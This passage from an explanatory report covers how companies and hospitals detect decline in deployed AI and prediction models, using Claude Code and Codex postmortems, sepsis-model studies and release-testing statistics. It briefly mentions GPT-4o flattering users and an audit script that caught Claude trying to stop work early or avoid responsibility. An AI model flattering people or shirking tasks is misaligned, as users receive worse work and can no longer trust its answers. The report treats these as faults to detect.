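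The routing fault would have been hard to detect in its first weeks even with a much less noisy test. If a fault affects a share *s* of requests and lowers accuracy on those requests by *d*, average accuracy falls by only *s* × *d*. Anthropic gives no figure for *d*, but if misrouting cut accuracy from 90% to 70%, the average would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall, a tester would need about 550,000 new questions before the fault began and as many after. Testing each group of servers separately would take only about 60 questions per group, because accuracy on the wrong servers would be lower by the full 20 points.

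The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's request went to a wrong server, their next message would probably go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted, and some of them had far worse results than the average suggests.

Anthropic said it would run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. That check can catch faults that barely affect accuracy. Suppose stray Thai characters normally appear in one English reply in a million, and a fault raises this to one in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 replies would then contain about ten cases, when even one would normally be unusual.

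### Codex, October 2025

Complaints about OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, grew after the company launched the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full time for a week, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause.

The team first moved all OpenAI employees to the setup customers used. It removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn on parts of a program for some users) and extended the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it. Then it ran tests on every kind of hardware and every version of the Codex command-line program since 0.40, and tested web search and two months of prompt changes.

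The program versions, web search and prompts had caused no regression. Some of the older hardware did slightly worse, and OpenAI took it out of service. A bug in how Codex picked tokens had made the model switch languages mid-answer, but in less than 0.25% of sessions.

*Compaction* may have mattered more. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and then continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, which alone could lower the overall success rate of an unchanged model, just as a changing mix of questions did for the phone company's assistant. A release test of short tasks would never trigger compaction.

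OpenAI improved the summaries, added a warning about long conversations and made the investigating team permanent. Tibo doesn't estimate how much of the reported decline these causes explain, so some of that decline may not have been real.

### Claude Code, January to April 2026

In January 2026, an outside tracker that ran 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code showed a decline. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. In the same discussion, a co-author of the SWE-bench test warned that much of the movement in the tracker's score could be noise, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That seems right, because Bjarnason and colleagues saw scores up to 6 points apart when they repeated a run on 500 tasks, and with a tenth as many tasks the spread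 should be about three times as wide. The decline may have been caused by the fault, or by noise that happened to coincide with it.

The next decline lasted longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three separate changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the program sometimes seemed to have frozen. Its tests had detected a decline, showing "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort but much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged that the time saved was worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Most people still stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

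On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. The new code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.

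Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave its code-review tool the same faulty code with enough context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

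On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

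Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks either set contained. The first set may have been too small, since reliably detecting a three-point fall takes about 500 repeated questions or 1,600 new ones. Or it may have contained no tasks on which short answers hurt performance, in which case a larger set of the same kind would also have missed the fall. Because Anthropic mentions the drop in only one of the broader tests, chance may have exaggerated it, although the same result for two models makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

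The API was unaffected throughout, so a company that tested Claude every week through the API would have missed the problems its own programmers were having in Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who thought it deceptive to change the instructions after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old ones. The change meant that those results were no longer a baseline for the product.

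Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model every time it changed the instructions. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

### An audit of one user's logs

While Anthropic was still investigating, Stella Laurenzo published an audit on GitHub of 6,852 Claude Code session files. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a version with the same figures, includes a note that Claude produced the analysis from the poster's own data. The logs run from 30 January to 1 April and come from four programming projects.

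Unlike most complaints, the audit has a baseline. It compares later weeks with 30 January to 12 February, which it treats as the good period.

| Indicator | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

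These are good indicators of behaviour. A program can count them in existing logs without correct answers or a grader. The changes are also far too large to be sampling noise.

The audit's explanation, that the model got worse because Anthropic hid its reasoning from users, is less convincing. Anthropic phased in that change in early March, and Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that it affected only the display. He named two other changes: from 9 February, Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. The audit estimates that reasoning was already about 67% shorter by late February, before the lower default and the two later faults that Anthropic's postmortem gives as causes. Those three causes therefore can't explain how the decline began, though the 9 February change might.

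That change came with a new model. If the user switched to Opus 4.6 when it was released, most of the data from the good period came from its predecessor, so part of the difference is between the two models.

The user's work also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but by early March was running five to ten or more, across ten projects. API requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the last period. An agent working alone in a big new project may read and edit files in different proportions from one that a programmer is watching closely. Running the same few tasks in February and March would have separated the two explanations.

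One of the audit's most striking numbers may have no baseline. A script that caught the model trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But its author added each phrase to the script after seeing the model use it. If the script didn't exist in February, the count for that month would be zero however the model behaved.

Even so, InfoQ notes that the symptoms described in the audit closely match the causes Anthropic found, although Anthropic's postmortem does not verify every claim in the audit.

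### Complaints and polls without a baseline

Other evidence from the same weeks was much weaker. In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a programming benchmark called BridgeBench, claimed that Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.6, citing a fall in its accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week on a test for fabricated answers. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) and VentureBeat report that Paul Calcraft, a software researcher, replied that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. He added that on the six tasks in both runs, the model's score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabrication.

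BridgeMind had mistaken a change in the test for a decline in performance. When Okoth's article appeared on 13 April, Anthropic had already restored the higher effort level and fixed the caching bug, and it had not yet added the brevity instruction. Many users had been right that Claude Code had got worse, but BridgeMind's result was not evidence of that.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions that complaints may also come from habituation, as people get used to what once seemed magical and start to notice the flaws. Dissatisfaction would then rise steadily even if the model never changed.

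Google's Gemini drew similar complaints in the autumn of 2026. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll of Android Authority's readers with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% said that Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said it had not, and 14.6% were unsure. Among respondents who use Gemini, just under 65% said it had got worse.

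With that many votes, the sampling error is only about three points either way, but the poll has larger problems. Readers chose whether to vote, and the question followed reports that Gemini was getting "dumber". If only 20% of Gemini users thought it had got worse, but they were seven or eight times as likely to vote as the others, the poll would still show about 65%. The voters also didn't share a reference point. One commenter compared Gemini with how it had been in December 2025 and with a rival product. Another estimated that the answers had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five". Anyone with old answers to the same questions could check a claim like that in an afternoon.

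The poll shows that many readers are unhappy, which Google has reason to care about, but it can't show whether the model changed, Google changed the product around it, or the readers now expect more.

Complaints are more informative if a company knows how many it normally gets. If the average is 20 a day, random variation has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 40 in one day is unlikely to be chance, though the cause may be a popular social media post rather than a fault in the model. Reports about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at the time. Specific, reproducible examples help even more than counts, and Anthropic thanked the users who sent them for making it possible to find the Claude Code faults.

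Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the many complaints that spring were grounded in real problems. But these cases can't show how often complaints are justified, because a company that investigates and finds nothing rarely publishes a long account of it. The Codex report comes closest to such an account.

Customers who depend on a model may also have to act before the provider knows much. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), dated 27 October 2026, listed three affected API services but did not give the cause or size of the degradation. A customer with a stored baseline could have rerun its own test that morning and compared the results.

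### Why the tests missed the faults

| Fault | Time until the fix | Why testing did not prevent it | What would probably have detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 4 days | No indicator for flattery | A sycophancy test with a limit set before release |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 30 days | Small share of traffic, noisy tests | The same questions on each group of servers |
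| Codex's language switching | Not published | Under 0.25% of sessions | A count of answers that change language |
| Claude Code's lower effort | 34 days | Tests found a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | A trial that asked users which setting they preferred |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | Needed an idle session, and internal versions hid it | A test on the public build with an hour's pause |
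| Claude Code's brevity instruction | 4 days | Tests too narrow or too small | The broader set that Anthropic used later |

More test questions would have helped with at most two of these faults, the misrouting and the brevity instruction. For the misrouting, dividing the existing questions among the servers would have taken far less work than adding more questions. No number of questions about mathematics or programming would have revealed that GPT-4o had started to flatter people.

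Users also noticed the flattery more quickly than the other faults they reported at length, probably because everyone using the updated model could encounter it. The misrouting affected less than 1% of requests for its first three weeks, and the lost reasoning affected only people who returned to a session after leaving it. A fault that is rare or occurs only under certain conditions can therefore last longer than a worse one that everybody sees.

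Testing a different build from the one customers use is the easiest of these mistakes to correct, but both companies addressed it only after complaints. OpenAI moved its staff to the customers' version of Codex in October 2025, and Anthropic promised a similar change for Claude Code six months later.

Anthropic's earlier repairs may have worked where it applied them. After the faults of 2025, it promised to test its production systems continuously, and in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the models were unaffected. The new faults were in Claude Code, a product built on top of those systems, where Anthropic's tests were still too narrow.

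## What medical prediction models show about baselines and decline over time

The accounts of Claude and ChatGPT getting worse come mostly from the companies that run them, but outsiders can check the evidence from medicine. Hospitals record what happens to their patients whether or not anybody is studying a model, so researchers can compare each prediction with the outcome. Hospitals also keep some prediction models for years without changing them. If one of these models seems to get worse, the cause must be in the patients, their care, the records or the way researchers measured the model's performance.

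### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without.

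*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who got sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

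Nobody had shown that the model ever did better at Michigan, so the lower result there doesn't establish a decline. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic had measured its baseline. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, of the Michigan team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. The gap of 13 to 20 points therefore combines an instrument change with a lab-to-field gap, and nobody has published separate figures for the two.

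The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the score jumps at 12:15, the prediction may be correct but comes too late to help. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite an earlier evaluation by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only scores from before treatment counted.

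Later studies mostly agree with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.70. The low values go back to the model's first years of use, so a poor baseline explains them better than drift does.

The same model's alert rate did change over time in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The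 total number of alerts also rose by 43%. Michigan switched the alerts off in April after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct.

### The revised model and its many baselines

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's range for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's baseline was about right. The exact baseline is still uncertain, because Wong, Currey and colleagues got Epic's range from a video meeting with two of its employees, while Dutta and colleagues give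 it as 0.84 to 0.88.

The AUC also excludes patients who already had sepsis in their first hour, because the new version is unreliable during that hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alert level that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives advance warning of only about 42% of all cases.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and evaluated the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the third would record a 0.09 drop in AUC without any change in the model or its patients.

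The evidence on early warning is mixed. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new version does not perform significantly worse when they count only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, the AUC they report under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. In the four-system study, a similar restriction lowered the AUC by only one to three points.

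### Models that still rank patients well but get the risk wrong

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) studied decline over many years. They used admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 to build seven models that predicted which patients would get a kidney injury in hospital. They then tested each model on nine later years of admissions.

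All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, but their calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) got worse because they overestimated risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network, two machine learning methods. In the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which also covers deaths within 30 days, Davis (2017) links the growing overestimates to falling rates of injury and death.

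A model can still rank patients just as well after such a change. Suppose 9% of patients get a kidney injury in the first year, and better care then lowers everybody's risk by a third. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC hardly changes, but the model still predicts 9% on average when the real figure is 6%. A hospital that takes an expensive precaution for everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would now be taking it for some people whose real risk is under 7%.

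In two recent studies of health surveys, a model's AUC barely changed while the ratio of actual to predicted cases shifted, though neither study followed a tool in use. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later surveys. By 2024 the AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases had fallen from 101% to 79% of the number predicted. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) reports a steady AUC of about 0.86 for a score built in 2015, while actual cases were 83%, 92%, 102% and 90% of those predicted in successive surveys from 2017 to 2023. Lowering every prediction to match the 2017 results would have made the score too low by 2021, with about 24% more cases than predicted, so a single bad year is a poor guide to how much to adjust a model.

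In the closest test on current systems, *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert levels during that time. The table gives the values before release, in the first six months and afterwards. A *calibration slope* of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

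| Model | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The two measures have different scales, so the larger fall in the slope does not by itself show that calibration failed first. The intervals are better evidence. For model A, the slope's interval in the first six months lies entirely below its pre-release interval, and for model B the two barely touch. The AUC's intervals overlap for both models. Model D is an exception because its AUC fell as early as its slope and ended seven points down. A hospital that monitored only calibration could have underestimated the problem with D.

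Kopanitsa's three periods also help separate the lab-to-field gap from drift. Model A's slope fell by 0.13 between testing and the first six months, and by another 0.17 later. The first drop is probably mostly due to the lab-to-field gap, though a six-month average may already include some drift.

Loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the mix of patients. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, whereas the outcomes for model C took two to eight weeks to arrive. These are associations in four anonymous systems, so they don't show that filling in the missing data would restore calibration.

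Decline can be slow. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) reports only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide.

### A change in X-rays that accuracy did not reveal

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, using a model that detects 14 kinds of finding. When COVID-19 arrived, its typical lung pattern became common and fewer people came in with other illnesses, a change any radiologist would have noticed. The model's average AUC stayed about the same throughout the first wave, but a kernel test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change after a delay.

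The steady AUC may well have been correct, because a model can still recognise pneumonia in patients with COVID-19 without having a category for the new disease. But averaging over 14 findings also hid some changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

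The test on the images needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected an artificial increase in male patients only when the increase reached 40%. With 500 images, it did not detect even the largest increase, 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Kore and colleagues also describe how a fixed sample can hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its patient mix. The measured error rate is 11%. If the mix reverses, the real error rate rises to 19%, but the monthly check still gives 11%.

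### When treatment makes a good model look bad

Staff act on useful alerts, and their actions can invalidate the comparison with the baseline. Suppose a hospital first runs a model on 1,000 patients without showing staff the alerts. The model flags 100 patients, and 40 of those deteriorate. When the hospital turns the alerts on, staff treat every flagged patient and prevent half of the expected deteriorations. The last column of the table shows a different case, in which treatment has no effect but the model has become worse at choosing whom to flag.

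| | Silent run | Alerts on, treatment works | Model has got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Deteriorations among 900 other patients | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 97.8% | 97.8% | 95.6% |

In the middle column, the model is just as good as before and has spared 20 people, but its alerts appear half as accurate. A hospital that switched it off in response would lose that benefit. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call such a model a "victim of its own success" in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

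*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated the effect. When the alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured accuracy of the alerts was about 65% too low in relative terms, and sensitivity was about 40% too low. The share of unflagged patients who stay well was unaffected, as in the table, because staff had no alert to act on. This share is therefore a useful check, provided that staff respond only to alerts and the patients haven't changed.

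Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

True accuracy of alerts = measured accuracy + harms prevented by the model / patients flagged

In the example this is 20/100 + 20/100 = 40%, the value from the silent run. Nobody can observe the 20 prevented deteriorations, so the hospital has to estimate them from how many more patients got treatment and how well the treatment works. It can't test whether that estimate misses an important difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or visit, so it doesn't directly fit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

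Hiding the alerts for a random group of patients would give a clearer answer, but once staff rely on a model's alerts, withholding them may put those patients at risk. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead, although such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If the hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, the patient doesn't get one and dies, and the prediction appears correct. When the hospital retrains the model on such cases, the predicted chance falls to zero.

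Sepsis alerts can have a similar effect. The research definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. It may also have favoured the new version over the old one, since only the new version was sending alerts. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch. This is somewhat reassuring, but the alerts could also have prevented about as many cases as they added to the record.

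Some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured could also come from successful treatment. Models A and B, which lost the most calibration, were the two that prompted staff to act on high-risk patients. Treatment prompted by predictions can't explain the drift that Davis and colleagues found, because they tested their models on past records and no doctor had seen the predictions.

### Measuring a model on the hospital's own patients

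The four-system study shows why a hospital can't simply copy another hospital's settings. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study, Michigan needed an alert level of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's level, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's. Alert accuracy also differed, with sepsis in about 13% of flagged patients at Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. A hospital that took Oregon's 26% as its baseline and then measured 13% might look for a fault that didn't exist.

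Even so, Wong, Currey and colleagues note that US health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. Mass General Brigham ran a local test before deciding whether to use the new sepsis model. Its staff matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every patient, but no clinician saw the scores. The team then compared the scores with the outcomes and read 35 patient records to check that its database queries identified sepsis correctly.

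The silent run gave the hospitals a baseline that no alert had influenced. At the best-balanced alert level, the model would catch 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would also flag 21% of all visits, and staff would have to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced level was 18 instead of 9. Weekly checks found no drift during the study.

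Dutta and colleagues don't report what this work cost, but it took specialists' time and five and a half months of running the model silently. Small hospitals also see too few sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely in that time. Even if a model catches 60 of 100 cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. The two smallest hospitals in the group had 102 cases between them during the silent period, so either one alone would need most of a year to collect 100.

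A silent run is also hardest to arrange where an older model is already in use. The hospitals in the four-system study could not run both versions silently because their staff depended on the alerts. The practical time to measure a clean baseline is therefore before the first model is put into use.

### Language models in clinics

Language models have not been in clinics long enough for anyone to have a nine-year record like that of Davis and colleagues. The output of a language model is also harder to check. A sepsis prediction can eventually be checked against the patient's record, which may never show whether a chatbot explained the discharge instructions clearly.

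*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2026) argues for monitoring a language model's capabilities instead of monitoring each task separately, the way hospitals monitor a sepsis model. It says a conventional model learns one task from one population, so it will "always degrade" when the population changes, while a language model has much broader training and many uses. The minor drift in the veterans' risk model suggests that "always" is too strong, at least over a few years. A good general score for summarising text would not rule out a failure in one clinic's discharge letters, so a hospital would still need some tests of its own tasks.

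The supplier can also change a language model without the hospital's knowledge. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a model's tone, how it describes risks and how readily it sends patients for urgent help can change after the hospital has approved it. The paper proposes regular checks with forced-choice questions, in which the model picks from fixed answers. A hospital could then count changed answers without a grader.

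Such a check would not catch every problem. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, separates suppliers' updates from changes in the laboratory itself, such as new analysers or new normal ranges for a blood test. If a normal range changed and the model kept applying the old one, its answers to the fixed questions would stay the same, so the hospital also needs its staff to mark recent cases.

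## Deciding when a deviation means that the system needs more work

An organisation that finds a difference from the baseline needs to determine whether the difference is real or could be due to chance, whether it is large enough to matter, and what caused it.

A real fall in the score doesn't always mean that the assistant needs work. With a very large sample, we can detect a fall too small for any customer to notice. Even a large fall requires no work on the assistant if it comes from a stricter grader. A small sample has the opposite problem, because it can miss a serious fall.

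The table classifies changes by statistical evidence and practical importance, for a company that decided beforehand that a fall of three percentage points or more matters. The examples are 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Interval entirely above −3 | Interval includes −3 | Interval entirely below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval entirely below zero | −2 to −0.5: a small, real fall. Keep the system and add the loss to a running total. | −5 to −1: a real fall of uncertain size. Look for the cause and mark more answers. | −8 to −4: a serious fall. Limit the harm now and find the cause. |
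| Interval includes zero | −2 to +1: no fall that matters. Carry on. | −6 to +2: not enough evidence. Mark more answers before deciding. | Cannot happen |

Both results in the bottom row count as "no significant change". A company that treats them the same way will find fewer problems if it tests less.

### Minimum values, margins and a third verdict

The simplest release rule is a fixed minimum for each indicator. In an example about a model that writes code, Chishti and colleagues require more than 95% of database programs to pass their tests, all structured output to have the right format, and no program to break a security rule. They admit they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. A rule that allows no violations should also specify a sample size, because finding none in 20 programs is still compatible with a true violation rate of 14%.

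A system can score above the minimum by chance even when its true value is below it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts for tests of AI agents. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a minimum of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs is inconclusive, because the interval runs from 79% to 96%. An agent that succeeds in 180 of 200 runs has the same 90% score but just passes, because the additional runs narrow the interval.

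A fixed minimum can still let through a large decline. If the phone company requires 85%, a new version with 86% passes even though customers now have one with 92%. The company can prevent this with a *non-inferiority test*, which checks that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin *m*. If *D* is the new accuracy minus the old one, the rule is

Release if *D* − 1.645 × SE > −*m*

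Suppose *m* is three points and both versions answer the same 500 questions. The new version makes 20 errors that the old one did not and corrects 15 of the old one's errors, so *D* is −1 point and the standard error is √35 / 500, or 1.2 points. The left side is −2.9, so the new version just passes. With 200 questions, eight new errors and six corrections, *D* is still −1 point, but the left side is −4.1, so the company doesn't have enough evidence to release.

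A common but much weaker rule is to release unless the test finds a significant fall in performance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this rule with the non-inferiority test in a simulation of a product with 32 groups of users and 512 test cases per group. One group's true loss was slightly beyond the tolerance. The weaker rule released the new version in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. With 32 groups, a tester who wants few false alarms has to demand stronger evidence of harm in each one, so a harmful version gets through more easily. The non-inferiority test requires no such correction, because a new version has to pass in every group, including any that it harms.

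The loss in that simulation was 2.2 points against a tolerance of 2.0, so most of these releases would have done little damage. But the weaker rule also allows large losses if the test is noisy. In another example from the paper, the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. The new version passes the weaker rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

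The stricter rule rejects good versions as well as bad ones. Zhang, Wu and Qian also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one set of runs, the candidates for release averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy, compared with about 94.8% for the old version, and none of them passed. The researchers had only 35 to 37 test cases per digit and used a bound that allows for the worst possible variation in scores. By their formula, the margin of error with so few cases is about 41 points. A candidate would have had to be 38 points better on every digit, which is impossible when the old version is already right about 95% of the time.

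*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a less demanding system, which an IT consulting firm uses for assistants that answer questions from a client's documents. Its four outcomes are promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable", which prevents missing data from counting as a pass. The statistical part estimates the probability that the new version is more than three points worse than the old one. In the stricter of two settings, a 40% probability leads to a review and an 80% probability leads to a block.

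In simulations with 200 cases per version, this setting promoted 22% of versions that were really five points worse and held back 24% of versions that had not changed. Simply comparing the two scores, with the same three-point allowance, promoted 29% of the worse versions. On the same cases, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level would release only about 1% of the worse versions, but also only about 22% of the unchanged ones. With 200 separate cases per version, no rule can reliably both block worse versions and release unchanged ones, so the company needs more questions or a paired comparison.

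Inconclusive evidence also doesn't show that a deviation is harmless. In *Predict Before You Deploy*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied robot-control models compressed to save memory. They ran each compressed model on stored observations and measured how far its actions differed from the original model's. They accepted a model if the difference was no larger than one that had already proved harmless, rejected it if the difference was at least as large as one that had proved harmful, and otherwise deferred the decision to a full trial. They reached a decision without a full trial in 21 of 28 new cases, and later trials confirmed all 21 decisions. The seven deferred cases included some harmless ones and one in which the success rate fell by 33 points.

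### Testing until something passes

These error rates apply when the company tests one version once, but not when it tests many versions and releases any that passes. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful to release. At least one passed an uncorrected test in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced that share to 3.0%.

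Checking the results repeatedly has a similar effect. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) studied automatic improvement of robot software and found that stopping an ordinary paired test as soon as it looked favourable raised the rate of false promotions to 16%, about three times the intended rate. Two tests designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 1%. According to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), companies already use such tests to decide on software releases.

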